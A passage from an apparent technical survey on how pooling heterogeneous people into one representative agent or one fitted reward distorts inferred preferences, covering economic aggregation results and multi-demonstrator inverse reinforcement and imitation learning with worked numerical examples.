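Jerison's own results suggest that conclusion is too strong, because they show that the conflict has limits. If everyone is at least as well off in a new situation, each person's new bundle must cost at least her old income at the old prices. Otherwise she could have bought it and used the leftover money to do better. The new total must therefore cost at least the old total income, so the representative did not reject a strictly cheaper total when she chose the old one. The representative's direct choices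 can't contradict a unanimous preference, and the conflict can arise only through chains of choices at the prices in between.

This keeps the disagreement small for many standard models. If the representative always spends half her income on each of two goods and one price doubles, the compensation she needs differs from what the actual consumers need by no more than about 6%. Jerison also tested a model by Robert Lucas in which the representative would give up 42% of her initial consumption to double consumption growth from 3% to 6%. In his worst examples, the error was less than 3.4%. Jerison (2006), a later version of the paper, adds that large conflicts require a Giffen good, one that the representative buys more of when its price rises.

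### Consistent people, inconsistent group

Differences in patience cause another problem. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, consider a group that shares one stream of benefits, like a couple deciding when to spend their savings. Person $i$ values the stream at $\sum_t \delta_i^t\, u(c_t)$, where $\delta_i$ is her discount factor. Each person is time consistent, meaning her plans don't change just because time passes.

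Suppose the couple have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and maximize the average of their utilities. A benefit $t$ periods away then has the weight

$$D(t) = \tfrac12\big(0.9^t + 0.5^t\big)$$

The ratio $D(t+1)/D(t)$ is the couple's one-period discount factor at that distance.

| Trade-off between periods | One-period factor |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.70 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.76 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.81 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.88 |
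| 10 and 11 | 0.90 |

The couple can have 10 units of benefit now or 12 in the next period. They take the 10, because $0.70 \times 12 = 8.4$. If the choice is between 10 units in period 5 and 12 in period 6, they plan to wait, because $0.88 \times 12 \approx 10.6$. But when period 5 arrives, the choice is again between now and the next period, and they take the 10. Neither person alone would change plans. The patient one always prefers to wait, because 12 units one period later are worth 10.8 to her now, and the impatient one never does, because they are worth only 6 to him.

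The arithmetic is the same as for the monthly passes in the previous section. The weight that the impatient partner puts on future periods shrinks faster, so the couple's joint valuation of distant periods mostly reflects the patient partner's preferences. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on period $t$ is $\int_0^1 \delta^t\, d\delta = 1/(1+t)$, which is the hyperbolic discounting that psychologists often attribute to individuals. An analyst who estimates one set of time preferences for a mixed population may therefore find a bias toward the present that nobody in it has.

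If a single discount factor described a weighted average of the members' utilities, $D(2)$ would equal $D(1)^2$. The difference $D(2) - D(1)^2$ is the variance of the members' discount factors, here $0.53 - 0.49 = 0.04$, and it is zero only if they are all equally patient. Jackson and Yariv proved more generally that if a smooth way of combining the members' utilities into one respects unanimous preferences and is time consistent, it must follow a single member's preferences.

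Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that the theorem assumes more than time consistency. It also assumes time invariance, meaning that the group ranks future streams in the same way at every date. If the group may change its members' weights, it can carry out its plans. The weights must follow

$$w_i(\tau) \propto w_i(0)\,\delta_i^{\tau}$$

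For the couple, the patient partner's weight grows from 50% at the start to about 95% by period 5. The couple's discount factor for the next period is then $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.88$, as planned, so they wait. Millner and Heal are right that inconsistency isn't inevitable, but the couple avoid it only by reducing the impatient partner's weight to about 5%. Their reply also doesn't justify a representative agent with one constant discount factor, which an ordinary Markov decision process assumes.

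People who decide for others seem to have the same problem. In the laboratory experiments in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014), three quarters of the subjects acting as social planners were biased toward the present, and fewer than 2% were time consistent.

### The case for keeping the representative

The main theoretical defense relies on complete markets, in which people can borrow freely and insure against any event. Under standard assumptions, trade then leads to an efficient outcome, and an efficient outcome maximizes some weighted sum of people's utilities. The representative's utility from total consumption $C$ is the largest weighted sum that anyone could achieve by dividing it up:

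$$U(C) = \max_{c_1, \dots, c_n} \sum_i \lambda_i\, u_i(c_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i = C$$

The welfare weights $\lambda_i$ reflect who is rich and who is poor, not a moral judgment. *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (Jerison, 2023) gives a stronger result. If a planner with a social welfare function would consider the income distribution optimal at all prices, then total demand is that of a representative consumer with the planner's preferences.

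But the weights apply to only one equilibrium, and a policy that moves wealth between people also changes the weights. Kirman's example is a study by Kupiec and Sharpe of margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. The requirements constrain only some investors, so the representative agent that matched the market before the policy no longer matches it afterwards.

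Real markets are also incomplete. In *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, An, Chang and Kim (2008) simulated an economy in which people could not fully insure themselves and could work only fixed hours or not at all. A model with a single household could reproduce the resulting aggregates only if the household's preferences were unstable or violated the usual assumption of diminishing returns. An, Chang and Kim note that economists often find the same thing when they fit a single household to aggregate US data.

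A more modest defense of the representative agent is that it only has to predict behavior. Jerison points out that data on total purchases over time rarely contradict the hypothesis of a single rational consumer. But these data are a weak test, because in a growing economy people can usually afford last year's basket and more, so contradictions have few chances to appear. Still, if prices and incomes keep moving together as they did in the past, a representative agent fitted to past data may forecast well. It is much less reliable for predicting the effects of a policy that changes who has the money or who faces which prices.

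### From demand to choice frequencies

Gorman and Debreu added up purchases, and Jackson and Yariv added up utilities. None of these results is about inverse reinforcement learning, where a pooled fit matches a softmax policy to how often people chose each action. Some of the conclusions also hold for pooled rewards, but most need a separate argument.

A representative agent exists when everyone has the same reward and differs only in fresh, independent taste shocks. As the first section explained, their choice frequencies are then those of one person who maximizes average value plus entropy. Simon Anderson, André de Palma and Jacques-François Thisse developed this link between random individual choices and a representative consumer, and *Welfare Measurement and Representative Consumer Theory* (Smith and von Haefen, 1997) extended it to what people would pay for better quality.

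Lasting differences don't rule out a representative either, at least for single choices. Let $v_k(a)$ be the value of option $a$ to type $k$, and suppose the analyst can attach a payment $x_a$ to each option, which everyone values equally. With $\beta = 1$, the drivers' average expected value is, apart from a constant,

$$W(x) = \sum_k \rho_k \log \sum_a \exp\big(v_k(a) + x_a\big)$$

The derivative of $W$ with respect to $x_a$ is the share of the population that chooses $a$, so an imagined person with this $W$ reproduces the crowd's choices at every set of payments. Jerison's conflict does not arise, because $W$ is an average of the drivers' own expected values and she therefore can't gain when everyone loses.

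However, like the imagined person in Golman's games, she doesn't follow the softmax rule, and a pooled fit assumes that she does. Take two options, let $v_k$ be the amount by which type $k$ prefers the first, and let $x$ be a payment for choosing it. A single softmax chooser with preference $v$ must match the crowd at every $x$:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v+x)}} = \sum_k \frac{\rho_k}{1+e^{-(v_k+x)}}$$

When $x$ is very large, almost everyone takes the first option, and matching the few who don't requires $e^{-v} = \sum_k \rho_k e^{-v_k}$. When $x$ is very negative, matching the few who still take it requires $e^{v} = \sum_k \rho_k e^{v_k}$. The two averages must therefore multiply to 1, which is possible only if all the $v_k$ are equal. For the earlier population in which 70% of drivers strongly preferred one road and 30% the other, the product is about 76. Gorman's condition allowed people to differ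 in $a_i$, but a single softmax rule can match choice frequencies exactly only if everyone prefers one option to the other by the same amount.

Debreu's result, by contrast, does not carry over, because the population's choice frequencies inherit a restriction from individuals. If a city opens a new road, no driver who follows the softmax rule becomes more likely to take any of the old ones, so the share of drivers taking each old road doesn't rise either. This restriction applies only to a single choice from a menu, because on a longer trip a new road can also change which drivers reach a later junction.

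Jackson and Yariv (2018) studied a different condition, that averaging utilities of a certain form gives another utility of the same form. When people share an outcome and differ in a single parameter $a$, the condition holds only if the utility has the form $h(a)f(x) + g(x)$. This excludes most of the utility functions that economists use, such as those with a constant degree of risk aversion. Rewards that are weighted sums of features meet the condition, since averaging the weights (3, 0) and (0, 3) gives (1.5, 1.5), another reward of the same form. But a pooled fit doesn't return that average, and for the three routes considered earlier it returned (−2.8, −2.8).

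If the city then opened the bypass from the same example, every driver would like it best, but this reward would rank it below the three original routes. This conflict can arise with just two ordinary types of driver and a middle route, without anything as unusual as a Giffen good. Jerison's representative had to match the population at every price and income, which keeps her errors small in many models. A pooled reward only has to fit the menus in the data, so Jerison's bounds don't apply to it.

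The result about patience depends on how people choose. Suppose the patient and impatient partners answer separately, as two equal groups in a survey, and the analyst pools their choices between 10 units and 12 units one period later. If they follow the softmax rule with $\beta = 1$, 35% of answers favor waiting when the 10 units are available immediately, and 54% when they are five periods away. This looks like a bias toward the present, partly because the impatient group hardly cares about either distant reward and answers almost at random. If both groups always choose the option they value more, half the answers favor waiting at every delay, so the apparent bias disappears.

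The pooled estimate is still wrong in that case. A single softmax chooser would split evenly between 10 units now and 12 a period later only if her discount factor were $10/12$, or about 0.83. If the survey had offered 15 units instead of 12, the same people would again have split evenly, and the estimate would have been 0.67. Each estimate describes a time-consistent person, but her estimated patience depends on the amounts the survey offered.

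## Simulated demonstrators whose rewards are known

The calculations so far have used only a few options and two or three kinds of person. Researchers use simulation to study the same errors in robot control, driving and repeated games. They choose the demonstrators' rewards, generate behavior from them, fit a single reward to all of it, and compare the fitted reward with the ones they chose. This comparison is impossible with data from real people because their rewards are unknown.

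However, the designer of a simulation also decides how much the demonstrators disagree. In the three-route example, strengthening the drivers' tastes changed the pooled weight from 0.10 to −6.6, while the average of their true weights rose from 0.25 to 2.5. A designer could have picked a case with a small error or a large one. Simulations can therefore show that an error happens and what causes it, but the size of the error in a simulation is weak evidence of its size in a real population.

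### Wrong rewards and bad policies

An experimenter can measure how far the estimated reward is from the true one, or how much a policy based on the estimate loses. These two measures can lead to very different conclusions. Routes A, B and M are worth 1.5, 1.5 and 1.8 units under the average of the two groups' rewards, but −2.8, −2.8 and about −3.4 under the pooled reward. The correlation between the pooled and average rewards is therefore −1, the worst possible.

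But the pooled softmax policy reproduces the drivers' choices, which earn 1.57 units under the average reward, compared with 1.8 for always taking M. An experimenter who measured only the policy would report a loss of 13% and might conclude that the reward was roughly right. If the city then opened the bypass, worth 3.6 units, the pooled policy would hardly use it, and the loss would rise to 56%. Testing a policy only in the original environment can therefore miss most of the error in a reward.

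### Buses with hidden differences

Bus-engine replacement is a standard test problem in structural estimation. For example, a manager might decide each year whether to keep a bus's engine, which costs more to run as it wears, or buy a new one. Some buses may wear out their engines much faster for reasons that aren't recorded. Arcidiacono and Miller used this kind of problem to test their method for models with hidden types.

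Their method avoids solving the whole decision problem again for every guess. A new engine is equally good whatever the state of the old one, so the value of replacing, $v_R$, is the same at every level of wear $x$. If $P_R(x)$ is the probability of replacing and $V(x)$ is the value of having an engine at that level of wear, the softmax rule gives $P_R(x) = \exp(v_R - V(x))$. For any two levels of wear, then,

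$$V(x) - V(x') = \log P_R(x') - \log P_R(x)$$

The left side is a difference between two futures, which normally takes a lot of computation to find. The analyst can estimate the right side by counting how often managers of each hidden type replace engines. In Arcidiacono and Miller's simulations, the method did well on computing time and precision.

A small version of the problem shows what goes wrong if the analyst ignores the types. Suppose an engine counts as new in its first year and as worn after that. Half of the buses run on easy routes and half on hard ones, but the file does not record which kind each bus runs on.

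| | Managers replace a new engine | Managers replace a worn engine | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy routes | 10% | 50% | 2.20 |
| Hard routes | 50% | 90% | 2.20 |
| All buses | 36% | 64% | 1.18 |

An engine that is kept will be worn next year, whether it is new or worn now. Future rewards therefore cancel in the comparison between the two columns, and the difference in log-odds equals the amount by which wear lowers the reward for keeping an engine. Wear lowers that reward by 2.20 units on both kinds of route, but the pooled fit estimates a reduction of 1.18, just over half the true value.

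Two errors described in earlier sections combine to shrink the gap here. The first is ordinary attenuation. If each kind of bus had half of the new engines and half of the worn ones, the pooled rates would be 30% and 70%, and the gap would be 1.69. The rest of the shrinkage comes from sorting. Managers replace engines on the hard routes so often that, once the fleet reaches a steady state, those buses have 64% of the new engines and only 36% of the worn ones. Many new engines are therefore in buses that will soon need another, which makes wear seem to matter less than it does.

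Suppose a manufacturer sells an engine that never wears. With a discount factor of 0.9, the pooled reward predicts that managers would replace it in 25% of years, for reasons the model treats as taste shocks. The true figure would be 20%, compared with 50% for the old engine. The pooled estimate of the cost of wear is badly wrong, but its forecast would probably be good enough for the manufacturer.

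### Learning from experience or from observation

Pooling can also lead researchers to choose the wrong theory of how people learn. Economists who run repeated games in the laboratory often compare two theories. In reinforcement learning, here a theory of human behavior rather than a method for training machines, people repeat whatever has paid off for them. In belief learning, people watch what others do, form expectations, and choose the best response. A belief learner therefore also considers what she would have earned from the option she didn't choose.

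Wilcox (2006) showed in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias* that when people's parameters differ, pooled estimation can produce what he called a severe bias toward reinforcement learning over belief learning. The bias appeared both when he compared how well the two theories fit and when he estimated their relative importance in a model that combined them.

In reinforcement learning, a person's next choice depends on her past choices because she only experiences the payoffs of options she took. As with the false habit, those past choices are also evidence of her lasting tastes, which the pooled model can represent only through the reinforcement term.

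Suppose that every day one of two roads, picked at random, is clear and the other is jammed, and that the radio reports which. All the drivers are belief learners, and respond to yesterday's report whichever road they took. Half of them like road A, which they take 95% of the time if it was clear yesterday and 80% of the time if it was jammed. The other half feel the same way about road B. An analyst fits

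$$\text{log-odds of taking A} = b\,z + c\,r$$

Here $z$ is 1 if A was clear yesterday and −1 if B was. The reinforcement term $r$ is 1 if the driver took A and found it clear, −1 if she took B and found it clear, and 0 if she sat in a jam. The true values of $b$ and $c$ are 0.78 and 0 for every driver.

Drivers who like A take it on 87.5% of days overall, so they make up 87.5% of those who took it yesterday. If A was clear yesterday, the share of yesterday's A users who take it again is

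$$0.875 \times 0.95 + 0.125 \times 0.20 = 0.856$$

The same calculation for those who took B gives 0.294. The log-odds are 1.78 and −0.88. In the model these must equal $b + c$ and $b$, so $b = -0.88$ and $c = 2.66$. According to the pooled fit, drivers respond strongly to their own good experiences and otherwise tend to avoid a road that the radio reported clear, but nobody in the population does either.

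Comparing fit is just as misleading, because the analyst would choose the reinforcement model, which describes none of the drivers. When she fits each model separately, the drivers' actual choices have a geometric mean probability of 58% under the reinforcement model and 51% under the belief model.

The size of this error depends on the drivers' tastes. Suppose drivers who like A take it only 78% of the time after it was clear and 43% of the time after it was jammed, and drivers who like B do the same with B. The true $b$ is still 0.78, but the pooled estimates are 0.63 for $b$ and 0.21 for $c$. The analyst would correctly conclude that belief learning matters more, but would still find some reinforcement that isn't there.

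Wilcox also found that estimators that let parameters vary between people greatly reduced the bias, even when they assumed the wrong distribution. That is encouraging because researchers rarely know the right distribution.

### Four ways to drive

In machine learning, most experiments of this kind measure the policy and not the reward. The highway simulation by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues is an early example. A car travels along a three-lane road among other cars and can stay in its lane or move left or right, including onto the verge. A human subject acted out four kinds of driver:

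- Safe avoids collisions and stays on the road.
- Student avoids collisions but doesn't mind leaving the road.
- Demolition hits every car but stays on the road.
- Nasty hits every car and doesn't mind leaving the road.

The learner then saw part of a new drive by Student and had to drive well according to Student's reward. One version used the expectation–maximization method to group the earlier drives and identify the new driver. Another treated all the drives, including the new one, as coming from one expert. A third ignored the earlier drives. The grouping method made much better use of the data, and Babeş-Vroman and colleagues concluded that mixing data from several experts is undesirable. They scored the driving, not the pooled reward, and plotted the scores without tabulating them.

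These drivers disagree about as much as drivers could. Half try to hit other cars and half try to avoid them, so the average number of collisions doesn't describe any of them. The result is strong evidence that pooling demonstrations can be harmful, but it doesn't show that pooling ordinary motorists' demonstrations would be comparably harmful.

The grouping method can also end up using one reward. If the learner is unsure which driver it is watching, it works out the probability of each type and averages their rewards accordingly:

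$$r'(s,a) = \sum_k \Pr(k\,|\,\text{new drive})\; r_k(s,a)$$

If the types' rewards are in comparable units, a policy that is best for the average reward $r'$ has the highest expected value given what the learner knows. This average is very different from a pooled fit. For the three routes, a learner with no information about a driver would give each type a probability of one half and choose M, which the pooled fit ranks last. So the problem comes more from fitting a single reward before separating the types than from acting on one.

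### Swimming in both directions

In *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations*, Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman (2022) tested a pooled learner on four simulated robots. The Swimmer's goals were moving forward and moving backward. The Hopper's were moving forward, moving backward and standing still, and the Half Cheetah's were moving forward, moving backward and flipping over. The Reacher was an arm with four colored balls to reach for.

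The pooled learner was generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behavior from the demonstrations. Bighashdel and colleagues measured how much reward the resulting policy lost under the true reward functions, on a scale where 0 matches the experts and 1 matches random behavior. They report that GAIL could not imitate the experts in any task with more than one intention.

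For Swimmer, that failure was built into the test. Suppose the experts swim a distance $D$ in their chosen direction, and a policy that doesn't know the goal swims a distance $d$ forward. If the reward depends only on progress, the average loss is

$$\tfrac12 (D - d) + \tfrac12 (D + d) = D$$

for any $d$ between $-D$ and $D$. A random policy that gets nowhere also loses $D$. So every policy that doesn't know the goal scores 1, even one that picks a direction at random and then swims perfectly. The result confirms that one policy can't satisfy opposite goals, but it provides no information about how inaccurate the pooled reward was.

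Bighashdel and colleagues' fifth task is more informative about disagreement because they varied it directly. A simulated driver set off toward one of two destinations along curved paths, and they changed the radius of one path to bring the two paths closer together or move them apart. GAIL failed at every setting. InfoGAIL, which is designed to infer the hidden goals while it learns to imitate, did well until the paths overlapped heavily, then got worse. Their own clustering method worked at every setting.

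The results with robots were similar. When there were four balls to reach for, their method assigned 97% of the experts' recorded states and actions to the right goal, compared with 52% for InfoGAIL. So a method that allows for several types won't necessarily find the right ones. Their method was also given the number of goals, which an analyst with real data would not have.

### Demonstrators who act differently but agree

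Separating demonstrators also has a drawback if they want the same thing. In *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020) simulated travelers who crossed a grid with puddles in the middle. One group ignored the puddles. Another wanted to avoid them, but its three members did so in different ways: one always set off upward, another always downward, and the third picked one of the two at random.

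The method grouped the travelers by reward and placed these three together. It could not recover the right weights from only the data of the traveler who went up, but it could when it combined her data with those of the traveler who went down. A single route around the puddles leaves the reward ambiguous, and a different route chosen for the same reason can remove some of the ambiguity.

Ramponi and colleagues show that an analyst who gives each style of behavior its own reward can lose useful information. Their theory partly explains why pooling people who share a reward helps. For a single reward, the bound on the expected distance between the estimated and true weights shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories, so four times as many trajectories from people who agree would halve it. Adding people who disagree would violate the bound's assumption that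 everyone shares one reward. Ramponi and colleagues did not fit one reward to both groups, so their results don't measure the harm from pooling people who disagree.

Their results also weaken the argument for pooling to save computation. With 100 demonstrations per traveler, their method took 1.5 seconds, compared with 93 seconds for the 2011 method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues. Part of the saving comes from a simpler task, since the new method's input labels each trajectory with the traveler who produced it.

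### A shared goal with personal styles

A study that did measure the pooled reward found a large error in one task and a small one in another. In *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) assumed that people share a goal but pursue it in different styles, as tennis players all try to win but play in different ways. They wrote the reward of a demonstrator with style $i$ as

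$$r_i(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + \alpha_i\, \tilde r_i(s,a)$$

where $r_0$ is the shared goal, $\tilde r_i$ is the style and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. Their method estimates both parts together and penalizes large style rewards, so that anything the demonstrators have in common tends to end up in $r_0$.

The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks and on a real robot arm that learned table tennis strokes from people. They knew the true reward, and so could measure the error, only in the simulations. In one simulation, a cart had to keep a pendulum upright, and the demonstrators had 20 styles, such as leaning the pendulum slightly to one side. In the other, a one-legged robot had to move forward quickly, by hopping or by crawling. The pooled baseline was adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward that scores demonstrations above the learner's own attempts. The researchers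 used both estimated rewards to score new trajectories of varying quality and compared these scores with the true task reward.

| Task | Styles | Correlation with true reward, one reward | Correlation with true reward, goal and styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 0.51 | 0.998 |
| One-legged robot | 2 | 0.89 | 0.943 |

A correlation of 0.51 means the pooled reward accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the true one. Chen and colleagues explain that the pooled reward overfitted some of the styles and failed to separate them from the goal, so it was unreliable for trajectories in the other styles. The pooled reward for the robot was much better, but we can't attribute this to the smaller number of styles, because the tasks also differed in other ways.

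The comparison also favors their method, because it received a label for each demonstration's style. Some of its improvement over the pooled learner may come from these labels. A fairer test would withhold them, but Chen and colleagues leave unlabeled demonstrations for future work.

They also fitted a separate reward to each pendulum style. These rewards had an average correlation of 0.64 with the true style preferences, compared with 0.78 for the joint method. The difference was only just significant in a one-tailed test ($p = 0.043$), but it agrees with Ramponi and colleagues' finding that estimating people's rewards entirely separately can waste data when those people have something in common.

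### Differences treated as mistakes

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use nearly the same equation to model demonstrators of unequal skill. They give demonstrator $i$ the reward $r + \varepsilon_i$ and her own rationality parameter $\beta_i$. They call $r$ the true reward and $\varepsilon_i$ her bias, and their method tries to estimate and remove these biases.

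They prove that a pooled fit performs only as well as the average demonstrator. If the true reward is $\theta^* \cdot \phi$ and each of $N$ demonstrators supplies the same amount of data, feature matching gives

$$\theta^* \cdot \mu_{\text{pooled}} = \theta^* \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mu_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \theta^* \cdot \mu_i$$

The left side is the pooled policy's expected reward, and the right side is the demonstrators' average reward. This is why the pooled policy earned exactly what the drivers did in the three-route example.

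In a grid world with five imperfect demonstrators, their method's policy earned 30.3% more reward than the policy from the pooled fit, on average over 121 combinations of bias and randomness. They also compared the estimated rewards for one of these combinations. The demonstrators had visited one corner too often, and the pooled fit overvalued it. Their method mostly corrected this error. In their other experiments, they measured only the policies.

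Two of those experiments used standard control problems (balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft), each with three simulated demonstrators. The scores below are relative to the best demonstrator.

| Task and demonstrators | Average demonstrator | Pooled | Biases modeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, biased and erratic | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.55 |
| Pole, biased but consistent | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
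| Lander, biased and erratic | 0.46 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Lander, biased but consistent | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

The pooled learner beat the average demonstrator every time, and it slightly beat the best one when the consistent demonstrators did the pole task. The proof covers learners that match a fixed set of features, and these used neural networks instead, so the results don't contradict it. The pooled learner probably did better because the demonstrators' biases were random and partly canceled when it combined their data. Pooling can therefore improve on individual demonstrators when their differences are independent mistakes.

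However, Beliaev and Pedarsani's method can't detect a bias that all the demonstrators share. Adding the same amount to $r$ and subtracting it from every $\varepsilon_i$ leaves everyone's behavior unchanged, so they can't guarantee that the method recovers the true reward. In practice they penalize large biases, so whatever the demonstrators have in common tends to be included in $r$.

Beliaev and Pedarsani, like Chen and colleagues, model a person's reward as a shared part plus a personal part. Chen and colleagues treat the personal part as a style worth preserving, while Beliaev and Pedarsani treat it as an error. The data can't show which is right, and neither can a simulation, because its designer decides in advance which part counts as the true reward.

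For the drivers on the three routes, either method could return shared weights of about (1.5, 1.5), with personal parts of (1.5, −1.5) for drivers in a hurry and (−1.5, 1.5) for drivers saving fuel. This summary is far better than the pooled fit because it ranks M first. But if an engineer took the personal parts to be biases, the system would treat every driver as mistaken about what she wants. It would send a driver who cares only about time down M even when A was open.

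## Imitation experiments with more than one correct behavior

Some drivers in the earlier examples did take Route M. When the action is a number, such as a steering position, a pooled fit can also settle on an action that no demonstrator took. Robotics researchers call this mode averaging, where a mode is one of several distinct ways of doing a task. Most of their evidence comes from imitation learning, which copies demonstrated behavior, often without inferring a reward. Their experiments therefore usually measure how well the copy performs, not what the demonstrators wanted.

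### Steering around an obstacle

An obstacle lies straight ahead. Half of the drivers pass it on the left by steering to −1, and half pass it on the right by steering to +1. Within each group, steering varies with a standard deviation of 0.2. An analyst who doesn't know about the two groups fits a quadratic reward:

$$r(a) = -\frac{k}{2}(a-m)^2$$

Here $m$ is the favorite position and $k$ sets how sharply the reward falls with distance from it. Under the softmax rule with $\beta = 1$, the probability of steering to $a$ is proportional to $\exp(r(a))$, which gives a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and variance $1/k$. Each driver's variance is 0.04, so each driver's own reward has $k = 1/0.04 = 25$.

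The pooled fit matches the mean and variance of all the steering in the file. The mean is 0. The variance is the variance within each group plus the squared distance from each group to the overall mean:

$$0.2^2 + 1^2 = 1.04$$

So the fitted reward has $m = 0$ and $k = 1/1.04 \approx 0.96$, which is 26 times too low. It describes careless drivers who aim for the obstacle, although the real drivers carefully avoid it. The same fit produces both mode averaging and the apparent noise described in an earlier section. If the obstacle extends from −0.5 to 0.5, a softmax policy with this reward hits it on 38% of trips, compared with 0.6% for the drivers, and a planner that maximizes the reward hits it every time.

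Behavior cloning skips the reward and trains a policy to predict the demonstrators' actions directly, but this doesn't help, because a single Gaussian policy fitted this way has the same mean and variance as before. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing driver who sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. The cloned driver averages the two and crashes into the obstacle.

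The middle can be a sensible compromise, though. If the numbers were cabin temperatures relative to 20 degrees, each driver would lose 12.5 units at a setting of 0, by their own quadratic rewards. At +1, half of them would lose 50 units and the rest nothing, an average loss of 25. The recorded numbers are the same in both cases, and they contain hardly any evidence of what happens in the middle because almost nobody chose it. The analyst has to learn about the obstacle from some other source.

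### Covering both sides or choosing one

Researchers call a maximum-likelihood fit mode-covering, because the divergence it minimizes, from the demonstrators' behavior $p$ to the policy's behavior $\pi$, makes it spread over every group's actions. Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse divergence:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}$$

This divergence penalizes the policy heavily for doing things that demonstrators rarely do, but only lightly for leaving out some of what they do, so a fit that minimizes it is mode-seeking. In the example of the drivers and the obstacle, the two divergences rank the same pair of policies in opposite orders.

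| Gaussian policy | Divergence from drivers to policy | Divergence from policy to drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 1.04 | 0.94 | 3.7 |
| Mean +1, variance 0.04 | 24.3 | 0.69 |

The 0.69 is $\log 2$, the loss from ignoring half the drivers. If 60% of them passed on the right, a policy that copied only those drivers would have a loss of $\log(1/0.6) = 0.51$ and one that copied only the others would have a loss of 0.92, so the mode-seeking fit would copy the majority. When the groups are equal, the side it converges to depends on where training starts.

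The reward inferred from the mode-seeking policy in the table has $m = 1$ and $k = 25$. This is exactly the reward held by the drivers who pass on the right, but it doesn't reflect the preferences of the other half, who would lose 50 units if a planner acted on it.

Ke and colleagues identified the divergence that each of several imitation methods minimizes. Behavior cloning minimizes the mode-covering divergence. Generative adversarial imitation learning, the pooled learner in the robot simulations of the previous section, minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. DAgger, in which the demonstrator specifies what to do in the states the learner reaches, minimizes an upper bound on the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

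They then tested the divergences on two problems small enough to check every policy. In one, the expert chose actions $a$ and $b$ equally often and never chose $c$. The learner could always choose $a$, always choose $b$, or use a policy M that mixed all three. Minimizing the reverse divergence gave a policy that always chose one of the expert's actions, while minimizing either of the other two gave M. The divergences differ a good deal in how often M can choose $c$ and still be the best option. Under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, M scores better than always choosing $a$ as long as it chooses $c$ less than half the time.

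The other problem was a 3 × 3 grid where the expert went around an undesirable center square in either direction. The reverse divergence again selected one of the expert's routes, while the other divergences interpolated between the routes.

In both problems, the learner did badly partly because none of its available policies could reproduce the expert's mixture of behaviors. Ke and colleagues also trained larger simulated robots, but those demonstrators had only one way of moving, so the evidence about multiple behaviors comes from the small problems. Training the robots was reliable only after the researchers mixed in some of the true reward. They also argue that imitating any one mode is often enough. This is reasonable when the expert has no preference between left and right, but it ignores drivers who have one.

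### Routes that nobody drove

A policy can match how often demonstrators take each action in every state and still behave unlike any of them. Suppose a trip has two junctions, and half of the drivers turn left at both while the other half turn right at both. The roads rejoin between the junctions, so every driver reaches the second one in the same state. A policy without memory can reproduce the frequencies in the data exactly by turning left half the time at each junction, but half of its trips will then combine a left turn with a right turn, which no driver did.

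But the policy's two turns are independent, so it takes each of the four possible routes on a quarter of its trips. Half its trips go left then right or right then left, which no demonstrator did. With $n$ junctions, the share of trips that mix left and right turns is $1 - 2^{1-n}$, or about 94% for five junctions.

Ke and colleagues prove that the divergence between whole trips is at least as large as the divergence between state–action pairs. Methods usually minimize the divergence between pairs, because the number of possible trips grows exponentially with their length. At the two junctions, the divergence between pairs is zero, but the divergence from the drivers' trips to the policy's is $\log 2$. Matching the pairs perfectly therefore doesn't usefully limit how much the trips can differ.

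Adding the previous turn to the state would give the right routes, but a reward fitted to that state would contain the false switching cost described earlier.

Another approach gives the policy an extra input that represents an intention. *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues, 2017) trained such a policy on unlabeled demonstrations from experts with different rewards. Training rewarded the policy for imitating the experts and added a bonus when a second network could infer the intention from the policy's actions. The policy learned, for example, to make a simulated walker run forward, run backward or jump.

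They trained it on shuffled state–action pairs, with no information about which pairs came from the same trajectory. This would be a problem at the two junctions, because a policy could assign one intention to the drivers' route with two left turns and the other to their route with two right turns. It could equally well assign them to left-then-right and right-then-left. Both policies match the pairs perfectly, and both make the intention easy to recognize from a single turn. The method probably worked for the walker because running forward and running backward involve different velocities, so the states show which actions belong together.

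Robots that plan repeatedly can also switch modes partway through a task. In *PRISM* (Bhaskar, Tokekar and colleagues, 2026), the policy proposes several action sequences, selects the most coherent one, carries out its first few actions and plans again. On real robots, success rates were 10–25% higher than with diffusion policies, and in one simulated benchmark the motion was at least 20 times less jerky. These results are only indirect evidence that the policy switches modes less often, since a policy can become smoother and more successful for other reasons.

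### Twenty-four ways past six obstacles

*Information Maximizing Curriculum* (Blessing, Celik and colleagues, 2023) tested mode averaging on human demonstrations. People used a gamepad to steer a simulated robot arm past six obstacles. There were 24 ways to do it, and the data contained four demonstrations of each.

Their method lets a policy ignore data it can't represent. It weights each demonstrated action $a_n$, taken after observation $o_n$, by

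$$w_n \propto \pi_\theta(a_n|o_n)^{1/\eta}$$

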